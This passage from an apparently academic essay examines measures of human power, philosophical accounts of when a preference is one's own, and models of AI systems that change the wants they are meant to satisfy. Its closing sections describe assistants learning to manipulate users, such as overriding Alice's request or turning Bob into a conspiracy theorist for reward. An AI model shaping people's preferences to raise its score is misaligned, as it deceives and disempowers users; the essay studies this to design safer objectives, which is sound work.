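where $w(x)$ is a positive weight for option $x$ that reflects how much a reasonable person might want it. New options can then only increase the total, and trivial ones increase it very little. However, somebody has to decide what is reasonable, which raises the same worry about paternalism as a list of capabilities. If they decide by asking everyone in the slave's position, and all of them have adapted, the weights on the forbidden options will shrink and the total will hide the loss again.

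### Measuring control in bits

A person may have many options on paper but little control over which outcome they get. Computer scientists have a measure of control called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the information capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states of the world:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)}\sum_{a,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}.$$

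Here $a$ is an action, $s'$ is a later state, and $p(s'\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to that state. The person chooses each action with probability $p(a)$, and $p(s')$ is the overall probability of reaching $s'$. The maximum is over all possible choices of $p(a)$.

Empowerment measures how much an observer who sees only the later state could learn about what the person did. If eight actions lead to eight different states, the observer can always tell which one the person took, and empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If all eight lead to the same state, or if the state is random whatever the person does, the observer learns nothing and empowerment is zero.

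Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this measure has no clear connection to achieving goals. They propose a metric of human power that an AI system could use to avoid disempowering people:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in G_h}C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

- $h$ is the person and $s$ is the present state of the world.
- $G_h$ is the set of goals the person might have. Each goal $g$ is a set of states that would fulfil it.
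- $C_h^g(s)$ is the probability, discounted for delay, that the person would achieve $g$ if they pursued it. It ranges from 0 to 1.
- $\zeta$ (zeta) is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

A person who can achieve any one of $k$ goals immediately and for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains the role of $\zeta$ by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With $\zeta=2$, the certain outcomes give $\log_2(1+1)=1$ bit. The coin tosses can lead to four outcomes, each with a probability of one half if the person picks the right coin, so they give $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits. Counting the possible outcomes would favour the coin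 tosses.

The metric also accounts for human error. Suppose each option on a menu of $k$ options fulfils a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, a menu of 19 options gives about 2.4 bits, but a menu of 100 gives only about 1.5, because the person picks the wrong option so often. Empowerment rises from 4.2 bits to 6.6 between the same two menus because it doesn't account for mistakes.

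None of these calculations requires knowing what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham leave out people's actual goals because goals change and nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. They tested the earlier version on a simulated robot and a person behind a locked door. The robot had no information about where the person wanted to go and tried only to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

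The metric also captures part of Pettit's concern. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain assumptions, an AI system can increase a person's power by committing to a policy it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around it. But if the person already predicts the system correctly, the commitment adds nothing to the person's measured power. Pettit would still object to an uncommitted system in that case, because it could change its mind.

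For a group of people, adding up everyone's bits could hide one person's loss behind another's gain. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores with

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where a higher $\xi$ (xi) gives more protection to the least powerful. Suppose $\xi=1$ and two people have 1 bit each, so that $P$ is 0. If one person falls to 0 bits and the other rises to 20, their average rises from 1 bit to 10, but $P$ still falls slightly below 0. No gain for the more powerful person could make up for the other's loss of their last choice.

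### From ten outcomes to three

Suppose Ana decides each year how her town will use an empty hall. She can choose from ten uses, including a theatre, a library, a car park and a storage depot. She wants a theatre, gets one, and rates her satisfaction at 9 out of 10. An AI system then takes over the hall and offers her only the library, the car park or the depot. She is disappointed at first, but after a few years the library is the only use she wants. She gets it and rates her satisfaction at 9 again.

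For the weighted measure, suppose the town set the weights before the change. Five uses, including the theatre and the library, have a weight of 1, and the other five, including the car park and the depot, have a weight of 0.2.

| Measure | Ten outcomes | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's satisfaction | 9 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Number of options | 10 | 3 |
| Weighted total | $5\times1+5\times0.2=6$ | $1+2\times0.2=1.4$ |
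| Empowerment | $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits | $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's metric | $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits | $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits |

The last two rows agree because Ana always gets what she chooses and each use of the hall is one possible goal. The calculation also leaves out any delay.

Suppose the system becomes unreliable, following Ana's choice only 80% of the time and otherwise picking one of the other two uses at random. The number of options and the weighted total stay the same, because all three uses are still possible. But empowerment falls to about 0.66 bits, and Heitzig and Potham's metric, with $\zeta=2$, falls to about 0.94.

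### When the measures mislead

Now suppose the system is reliable again and lets Ana choose among eight colours for the lines in the car park. She again has ten options: the library, the depot and eight versions of the car park. If each colour counts as a separate state and goal, empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's metric both return to 3.32 bits. But Ana still can't have the theatre or any of the other six uses she lost.

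Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, which can distort the metric by accident or through deliberate manipulation. They consider making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But a model of the world that distinguishes the eight colours would still contain more goals than one that doesn't.

The weighted total can stay at 1.4 if the eight colours share the car park's weight of 0.2. If each colour gets the full 0.2, the total doubles to 2.8. The measure therefore works only if someone recognises that the colours are variations on a single option. An AI system with the goal of looking generous would have an incentive to hide this.

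Heitzig and Potham also suggest that an AI system could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, and update the weights as it learns more. This would reduce the influence of trivial goals, but it could make the metric depend on people's adaptation. If the weights followed Ana's wants closely, almost all the weight would be on the theatre before the change and on the library afterwards. She can achieve the goal with most of the weight both times, so the metric would barely fall.

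The measures can also fall when nobody has a reason to mind. If the seven uses that Ana lost had been ways of storing toxic waste, the number of options would still have fallen from ten to three. Weights help here, but none of these measures is enough by itself to establish that a loss of power is a harm.

Measures that ignore people's present wants have a drawback too, because they can miss a campaign to change those wants. If the operators in history (b) of the town case sent out their messages before the handover, these measures would stay the same throughout the campaign and fall only when the system took over. To detect the campaign, someone would have to find out how the residents' wants had changed and who had changed them.

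## What makes a preference a person's own

Suppose an investigator discovers that the town's operators designed their messages to make residents lose interest in the budget. That would explain the residents' indifference, but a dull treasurer, a neighbour's good argument or the birth of a child could also cause it. Every preference has causes. Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that nobody begins life with a fully formed will of their own making. If a preference with causes could not be a person's own, nobody would have any preferences of their own.

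Philosophers have tried to work out which causes of a preference discredit it. The main answers concern whether people endorse the preference, whether they could accept how it came about, whether it responds to reasons, and whether they have self-respect and real alternatives.

### Wanting to have the want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from having a desire about one's own desires. A smoker's craving for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and her wish to be rid of the craving is a second-order desire. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is someone's own if they identify with it wholeheartedly, meaning they want it to move them to act and are not divided about this. If two addicts crave a drug equally but only one is glad to have the craving, then on this view only that addict's craving is their own.

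Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the more ordinary example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. Her desire to practise law is strong enough that she does it every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire. We can see what is wrong without knowing anything about her childhood, because the conflict is between desires she has now.

Frankfurt's view faces a problem when someone has interfered with all of a person's desires at once. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, retell a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and give her those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing and who deliberately trained himself to have no qualms about it. Sally wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. This surprises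 her, because she remembers how she used to be, but the desire fits her new values and she sees no good reason to resist it, so she kills him. She endorses her desire as fully as Chuck endorses his, so on Frankfurt's view it is just as much her own.

Frankfurt accepts this conclusion. He thinks the origin of someone's motives makes no difference to how autonomously they act. Others who agree point out that parenthood or a religious conversion can also change people radically in ways they don't foresee or control, and we don't usually treat their new values as foreign to them. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that it is reasonable to blame a manipulated person who maliciously injures you, because she has shown you ill will, whatever made her malicious.

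Talbert's argument is fairly persuasive about blame, but we can blame someone for acting on a desire without accepting that desire as a guide to what is good for them. In 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), someone manipulates Beth into wanting to study, and she is glad to have this desire. Beth might deserve credit for her essays, but it would still be odd for the manipulator to defend the manipulation by saying that she is happy with the result. Elster refused to justify an allocation by a preference it had caused for the same reason.

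### A history one could accept

Christman's answer is to look at how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out his three conditions for a desire to be autonomous:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. Their lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
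3. Their reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

This gives the expected result for Sally, who would have been horrified if the psychologists had woken her and explained their plan. Chuck, by contrast, set out to become the man he is.

Some influences start before a person has a formed self that could resist them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Paul Benson's example of a successful college student who regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and who spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. She absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had been aware of learning them. Christman could reply that such an upbringing inhibits self-reflection and so violates his second condition.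 But the student may reflect well on everything else, so he would need an independent reason to think her reflection fails here.

In later work, Christman asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected on how it came about. They would be alienated if they judged the desire to be bad or reacted to it with a negative emotion. This change matters a good deal for someone like Sally, because the answer now depends on her current values. Since those are Chuck's values, she might hear about the psychologists and be grateful to them.

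Christman himself also raises two difficulties in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). First, what people would have done in imaginary circumstances can depend on irrelevant accidents. Second, someone may love being able to play the piano but hate the methods their teacher used. Similarly, a resident of the town could resent the operators' messages but be glad to have discovered how pleasant a free evening is. Disapproving of how a preference arose is therefore not always a reason to disown it.

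### Responding to reasons

Another approach is to ask whether a preference would change if the reasons for it changed. Someone who avoids nuts because of an allergy test should become willing to eat them if she learns that the laboratory mixed up the samples. If no information could change her mind, her preference would look more like a phobia. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that this approach is about people's true interests, whereas Frankfurt's is about their true selves.

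Susan Wolf holds a demanding version of this view, on which people must be able to tell right from wrong. In her example, a sadistic dictator brings up his son JoJo to share his values. JoJo endorses those values completely and has no better self to return to. Wolf thinks JoJo isn't free, because his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with his values.

This approach explains why a good argument normally leaves a person's preferences their own, while conditioning often does not. But someone can implant good values too. Imagine that the psychologists make Chuck as kind as Sally used to be. He now notices when people are suffering, understands why that matters and spends his weekends helping them. He responds to the right reasons, so Wolf's condition gives no grounds for saying that his kindness isn't his own. De Marco and Cyr note that many people still think he deserves no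 credit for his good deeds, though some defenders of views like Wolf's are willing to praise him.

Outside thought experiments, it is often unclear which reasons should move people. If residents are unmoved by a report that the new budget neglects the school, they may be failing to respond to a reason, or they may care less about schools than the investigator does. Many philosophers distinguish governing oneself from governing oneself correctly, since otherwise anyone who makes a bad choice could seem to lack autonomy. A more modest test would be whether people respond to information about things they already care about. That test is less open to abuse, but it takes people's existing values for granted, even though somebody may have shaped them. It also shouldn't apply to every taste, because a person's hatred of coriander is still their own even if they can't be argued out of it.

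### Self-respect and real alternatives

Philosophers who write about oppression worry that a person could meet all these conditions and still have preferences that don't seem to be her own. Thomas Hill's example is the Deferential Wife, who puts her husband first without any inner conflict. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants, and happily moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she thinks them less important than his.

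Relational accounts of autonomy give more weight to people's social circumstances. Some require people to have self-respect or a sense of their own worth, which the Deferential Wife seems to lack. Stronger versions rule out certain preferences altogether, such as a preference for being subservient. Marina Oshana instead requires real power over the direction of one's life. In her example, two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological processes, but one lives in a society where she could not leave. On Oshana's view, that woman is less autonomous.

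Self-respect is a plausible condition for a preference to be a person's own, but people who defer to others don't always lack it. A monk who vows obedience to his abbot may respect himself and think that obedience is the best way to live. Marilyn Friedman similarly argues that people can knowingly rank other values above their own future autonomy.

The objection to making good social conditions a requirement for autonomy is that the requirement may harm the people it is meant to help. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) argues that if autonomy entitles people to run their own lives, and oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, then other people seem to have more right to overrule them. Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia spends time and money on her appearance and hides her irritation, because her colleagues would otherwise think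 her less competent or too aggressive. She didn't choose these rules, but she is right about how they work. Somebody who overruled her for her own good could easily damage her career.

Defenders of relational accounts can reply that Lydia needs better options, and that saying so implies nothing about her competence. Khader answers that we already have the idea of an opportunity and gain nothing by calling opportunities "autonomy". This seems right, particularly when the question is whether contentment hides a loss of power. If a preference could be one's own only when one had real alternatives, everyone who lost enough power would automatically have preferences that were not their own, and we could not ask whether a disempowered person is sincerely and autonomously content. It is clearer to say that the woman who can't leave lacks options, and to ask separately whether her wants are her own.

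### When the standards were shaped too

People examine their desires by some standard, and that standard also has causes. If a second-order desire makes a first-order desire someone's own, we can ask what makes the second-order desire their own. A third-order desire would raise the same question, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so there is nothing left to settle. But a manipulator could implant the decisiveness along with the desire.

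A manipulator can succeed without stopping people from reflecting. Weimer (2009) notes in *Beyond History* that implanted values can be so central to someone's identity that they use those values to judge the rest of their life and rarely judge the values themselves. Suppose the town's messages taught residents to value efficiency above everything else. If someone asked them whether they had been right to give up their meetings, they would think it over honestly and say yes, because they remembered how long the meetings took.

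Mele and others illustrate the problem with psychological twins, two people who have exactly the same beliefs, values and abilities. One acquired them in the ordinary way and the other through brainwashing. Any test that depends only on a person's present state of mind must give the same result for both. Christman's later test depends on how each twin would react to learning where her values came from. It could in principle tell them apart, because one would learn about an ordinary childhood and the other about brainwashing, but the brainwashers could have made their victim indifferent to the origin of her values.

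Asking what people would want if they had full information, enough time and no pressure may not avoid the problem. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that choosing these conditions already expresses a preference about which of one's preferences should count. Some people think they discover what they really want in moments of strong emotion, and they would not accept calm reflection as the test.

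Weimer concludes that we have to look directly at how the values arose, whatever the person thinks of it. Christman objects that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who freely wants to form their preferences that way. A smoker might pay a hypnotist to take away her craving. The hypnosis bypasses her judgment only because she decided that it should. This suggests that both the process and what the person agreed to beforehand matter.

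The regress would make it impossible for people to trust their standards if they had to check all of them first. In practice, people can use some of their values to question others, and can talk to people who were not under the same influence. These checks work well against a narrow influence, such as an advertisement that makes somebody want a particular brand of shoes, because it leaves most of the person's standards unchanged. They work badly against an influence that changes most of those standards, so people are more likely to notice small manipulations than large ones.

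### Four ways to acquire the same want

Tom gives a tenth of his income to an animal shelter. He might have acquired this wish in several ways:

- **Upbringing:** his parents taught him from an early age to be generous to animals.
- **Persuasion:** a friend convinced him that the shelter does a lot of good with little money.
- **Advertising:** he kept seeing a poster of a sad dog.
- **Covert conditioning:** an app on his phone played a pleasant sound, too quiet for him to notice, whenever he looked at the shelter's logo.

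Most people would be much more suspicious of the app than of the friend. One difference is **concealment**. Tom knows about his friend's argument and can look for mistakes in it, but he can't guard against a sound he doesn't notice. Colburn's objection to covert influence therefore applies to the app but not to the argument. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Brown cites, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities. One of their examples is a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people feel "defeated" or "useless", which could help advertisers reach them at those moments. However, a cult that explained its methods openly could still deprive its recruits of sleep and leave them with values that are hardly their own.

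The second difference is whether the influence **bypasses judgment**. The friend's argument works only if Tom finds it convincing, whereas the app works even if the shelter wastes his money. The poster falls in between, because a picture of a sad dog conveys something true but also makes it harder to consider whether another charity needs the money more. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, whose values change as Sally's did, but because of an electromagnetic storm. Nobody hid anything from her or wanted anything from her. If her new values still don't seem to be her own, as many people think, then bypassing judgment can discredit a preference even when there is no manipulator.

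Upbringing is harder to assess, because a small child has little judgment to bypass and parents help to create it. Mele imagines a goddess who creates an embryo, knowing it will grow into a man called Ernie who will do exactly what she wants 30 years later. She doesn't bypass Ernie's judgment, because he doesn't exist yet when she acts. Anyone who thinks Ernie was still manipulated needs another explanation, such as the goddess's plan for him. For ordinary parents, it seems to matter more whether they teach their children to question what they have learned. Tom's parents may have done so, but JoJo's father did the opposite.

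The case of the kinder Chuck suggests that a good aim doesn't make the resulting want someone's own. The **shaper's aim** still matters, because a selfish one gives us a reason to expect trouble. If the app's owner earns a share of Tom's donations, they have an incentive to keep adjusting the sound until it works, and to keep using it after he can no longer afford to give. Nobody adjusts a storm this way, so a manufactured preference may be harder to escape than one that arose by accident.

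Finally, it matters whether the person can **reverse** the change. Weimer discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study it. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous but can't get rid of the desire, even though nothing was wrong with how she acquired it. Mele doesn't conclude that every permanent desire is a problem. Parents may be unable to stop loving their children, but they don't think it would be best to stop. In Mele's fuller account, a value can be inauthentic because someone acquired it in a way that bypassed their control and can't shed it for that reason.

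These features don't always occur together. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out relies partly on staff not thinking about it, but does so openly and lets them leave by filling in a form. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that such nudges have to be justified case by case. He worries that if AI systems frame most of a person's decisions, nudges that are harmless individually could add up to "autocomplete for life". It is unclear how powerful these nudges would be. Koralus mentions an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work, after correcting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

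### Judging by the old values or the new

Sally's old self would condemn the change in her, and her new self approves of it. It seems obvious that we should side with the old Sally, but the choice between selves is much less clear after what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, such as having a first child. The earlier self doesn't know what the new life is like, while the later self knows but judges it by values that the new life produced. Terlazzo holds that the same preference can be bad for the earlier self and good for the later one, but this doesn't settle which of them to consult when they disagree about whose values are authentic.

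If the earlier self always decides which values are a person's own, a man who used to find babies boring has lost his true values when he falls in love with his daughter. If the later self decides, nearly any change, including Sally's, is acceptable if it is thorough enough.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to both earlier and later preferences. Suppose that Maya scores an independent life at 8 out of 10 and life in a convent at 3. After ten years in a convent, she would score them at 4 and 9. With equal weights, each life averages 6, so the decision depends on whether the earlier or the later Maya should count for slightly more. Worryingly, averaging also raises an option's score when living with that option makes the person value it more. If the convent made Maya so devoted that she scored it at 10, its average would rise to 6.5 and it would win.

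How the change began matters. Novices usually live in a convent for a year or more before they take vows, and they can leave. Maya can't know in advance what she will come to value, but she can agree to find out. If somebody kidnapped her and converted her by force, she would not have agreed, even if she ended up with the same faith. This is a good reason to treat the two conversions differently, although it doesn't show which life is better for her.

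Maya could also find out how people like her have experienced convent life. Pettigrew thinks it is rational to use such evidence, but other philosophers dispute whether it can settle a choice like hers.

### Recommender systems and being oneself

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and streaming services, make similar inferences on a huge scale. They predict what someone will watch from what similar users have watched. Philosophers have recently disagreed about whether this makes people less themselves.

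Brown thinks it often does, because these systems learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to second-order desires. He quotes a simplified scoring formula that multiplies the probability of a "like" by 1, of a comment by 3 and of a share by 10, then adds 4 times the expected viewing time and subtracts points for things like clickbait. Suppose someone would watch two videos for equally long. They have a 30% chance of liking the first, which adds 0.3 to its score. The second infuriates them, and they have a 20% chance of posting an angry comment, which adds 0.6. The system will rank the second video higher, even if the viewer wishes they never got into such arguments.

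There is some evidence that people use their phones more than they want to. In an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, 78% of participants set limits on their screen time that they could not easily override, and kept using them until the final weeks, though nobody paid them to. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This suggests that many people have a habit they don't endorse, but it doesn't show that recommendations gave them new values.

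Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, criticise the usual justification for recommender systems, that they give people what they prefer. They argue that the research lacks a coherent account of which preferences matter for people's welfare. Without one, a rise in viewing time could mean either that a system has satisfied its users or exploited a weakness.

Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people be themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Casey Doyle objects to relying on algorithms to find out what is in our own minds, because it is up to us to make up our minds. Brown replies that House treated the recommendations as raising a question, which she answered herself. Bonicalzi and colleagues add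 that recommendations help people who would otherwise face too many options, and warn against comparing users with an imaginary person who isn't influenced by anything.

House's story is convincing partly because a playlist is unlikely to have changed her sexual orientation. In other cases, it would be hard to distinguish discovering a desire from acquiring one. Someone who watches sailing videos for six months may discover that they have always wanted to sail, or the videos may have made them want to. They could feel the same sense of discovery either way.

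People may also draw the wrong conclusion about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her family. The system chose the posts because of her neighbourhood, and an explanation of that choice would have prevented her mistake.

Brown recommends that systems explain their suggestions and ask users what they would like to see. But if people saw only what they had asked for, someone like House might never have come across the playlist. A system could instead tell users that they often watch things popular with a certain group and ask whether they want more. Many users ignore the controls they already have, so this would help only if people answered.

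### Four verdicts on the town budget

The four accounts differ on whether the residents' indifference to the budget is their own in the three histories of the town case. The table gives the most likely verdict under each account, assuming that in (b) the messages went out while the meetings still decided everything, and that all the residents have plenty of self-respect.

| | (a) Lost their say | (b) Tuned messages | (c) Chose to delegate |
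|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Yes, if they are glad not to care | Yes, if they are glad not to care | Yes |
| Acceptable history | Only if they would accept that powerlessness caused it | Probably not, as many would resent the tuning | Yes |
| Response to reasons | Yes, if their interest would return with their power | No, if important news about the budget no longer interests them | Yes |
| Self-respect and real alternatives | No | Yes before the handover, no after it | Yes, while they can switch back |

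The choice in (c) counts as a person's own on all four accounts. The endorsement test doesn't depend on why residents stopped caring, so it can't distinguish (a) from (b). The condition on real alternatives gives the oddest result. The residents' indifference in (b) meets it while the campaign is under way and fails it only after the handover, although the handover didn't change what they want. Christman's account best identifies what is wrong with the campaign, unless the messages have also taught residents not to mind.

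The indifference in (a) is only adaptive and in (b) only manufactured, but a preference can be both. If the operators abolished the meetings for good, expecting people to stop wanting what they could no longer have, the resulting indifference would be a response to limited options and would also serve the people who limited them. Elster doubts that rulers can produce desires so deliberately, but Laurin and colleagues found that people rationalise restrictions that seem final, which suggests how it might work.

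This difference affects what the town should do. In (a), Elster's test of giving the meetings back their power might revive residents' interest. In (b), the meetings still had all their power when residents stopped caring, so restoring it may change nothing. An observer could then mistake the empty hall for proof that residents never wanted a say. The town would first have to stop the messages and tell residents what they were for.

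## Why an AI system may change the wants it is meant to satisfy

The operators in history (b) of the town case deliberately tuned their messages to lower residents' interest in the budget. An AI system could produce the same result without anyone intending it. Suppose the town trains its system to maximise the score in next year's satisfaction survey. The system can raise the score by drawing up a better budget or by making residents easier to please. Training rewards a higher score however the system achieves it, so it will favour whichever method works better.

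*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her request and supports her unhealthy eating. The assistant changes what Alice wants, although nobody intended it to, and she ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

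### A model of changing wants

Researchers usually describe this kind of training as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function gives the step a score. Training looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total. Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward function is fixed. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

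$$M=\langle \mathcal{S},\Theta,\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},R_\theta\rangle.$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$ leads to a given new state of the world and a given new cognitive state.
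- $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the score that the person would give a step if they were in cognitive state $\theta$.

A person in one cognitive state can score a step that happens when they are in another. For example, someone can say today how they would want a system to treat them if they became addicted to gambling, but their addicted self might disagree. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Someone then has to decide which states' scores count.

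A person's cognitive state can change without their preferences changing. For example, a good mood may lead someone to give everything a higher score but still rank everything in the same order.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. Natural Bob never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Conspiracy-theorist Bob always wants to see it. An appendix gives the scores for a mathematically identical example:

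| | System does nothing | System influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and the system's reward at each step is the score he gives at the time. The first act of influence costs 100 points, because natural Bob judges it. Each later one earns 100, because by then a conspiracy theorist is judging. Let $H$ be the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward. Constant influence then earns

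$$-100+100(H-1)=100H-200,$$

while doing nothing earns $10H$. Influence wins once $90H>200$, which means from three steps onwards.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Always influence | Always influence, by natural Bob's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 | −400 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

After ten steps, the system has eight times as much reward as it would have earned by leaving Bob alone. An observer tracking Bob's satisfaction would see one bad score followed by nine excellent ones, even though all ten steps were very bad by his original standards.

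The result depends on the numbers, and one could object that natural Bob should have given a much lower score if he hated the idea so much. Carroll and colleagues reply that conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own scores to make influence worthwhile again, and the two could go on exaggerating their scores forever. Adding their scores together also assumes that a point means the same to both.

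Another of their examples shows how much depends on that assumption. A person starts in a state where they score inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence moves them to a state where they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states. Over three steps, doing nothing gives a total of 15, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing gives $0+20+25=45$. The system gets a higher total by making the person rate both actions more generously, without changing which one they prefer. Survey answers can rise in the same way after an accident if people's standards fall, but here the system has an incentive to lower those standards.

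Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people who have two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first once they leave it. If the highest achievable average score per step is greater in the second state than in the first, every policy that maximises the total score over a long enough horizon will move the person into the second state.

### Why the original wants are not a safe standard

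One remedy is to judge every step by Bob's initial preferences. This protects natural Bob, because a system that influenced him would lose 100 points a step. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the system scores highest by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, it does best by drawing him back in, because his new wishes don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Recording his preferences again every year may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will still ask for conspiracy theories.

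They also imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers record the wishes of a user called Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Even a system that serves someone's original wants can change those wants. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Suppose it does, and he finds that he hates being a poet. If only his original ambition counts, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

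People's original goals can still be a good measure of a loss of power, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* uses them this way. Using old goals as a measure does not stop people from outgrowing them, but a powerful system that pursues those goals might.

### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give a system. Several of them depend on a comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

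| Objective | Whose scores count | What it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Any change whose later rewards repay its cost | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist over three or more steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Any change that leaves the person approving of what happened | Influences Bob even over a single step |
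| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Any change that serves the original wants | Locks in bad starting points and can make the poet miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step under inaction | Any change that serves those wants | Can't help people to develop better wants, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided their cognitive state develops as it would under inaction | Help that leaves this development unchanged | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
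| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Whatever pleases immediately | Can favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the designers consider correct | Whatever that state favours | Designers may choose badly, and the system may still move people away from the chosen state |
| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state the person could reach | Only policies that no such state scores below inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

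Final reward, which scores every step by the wants a person ends up with, is the most permissive objective for a system that can change people. If the system influences Bob just once, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who looks back on that step and scores it at 100, whereas Bob without that influence would have scored inaction at 10.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total score of policy $\pi$ when the person judges every step from cognitive state $\theta$. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

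$$V_\theta(\pi)\geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for one cognitive state without making it worse for another.

This allows some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided would be worst, so the system may encourage either career. But natural Bob scores every act of influence far below inaction, so the system may not influence him.

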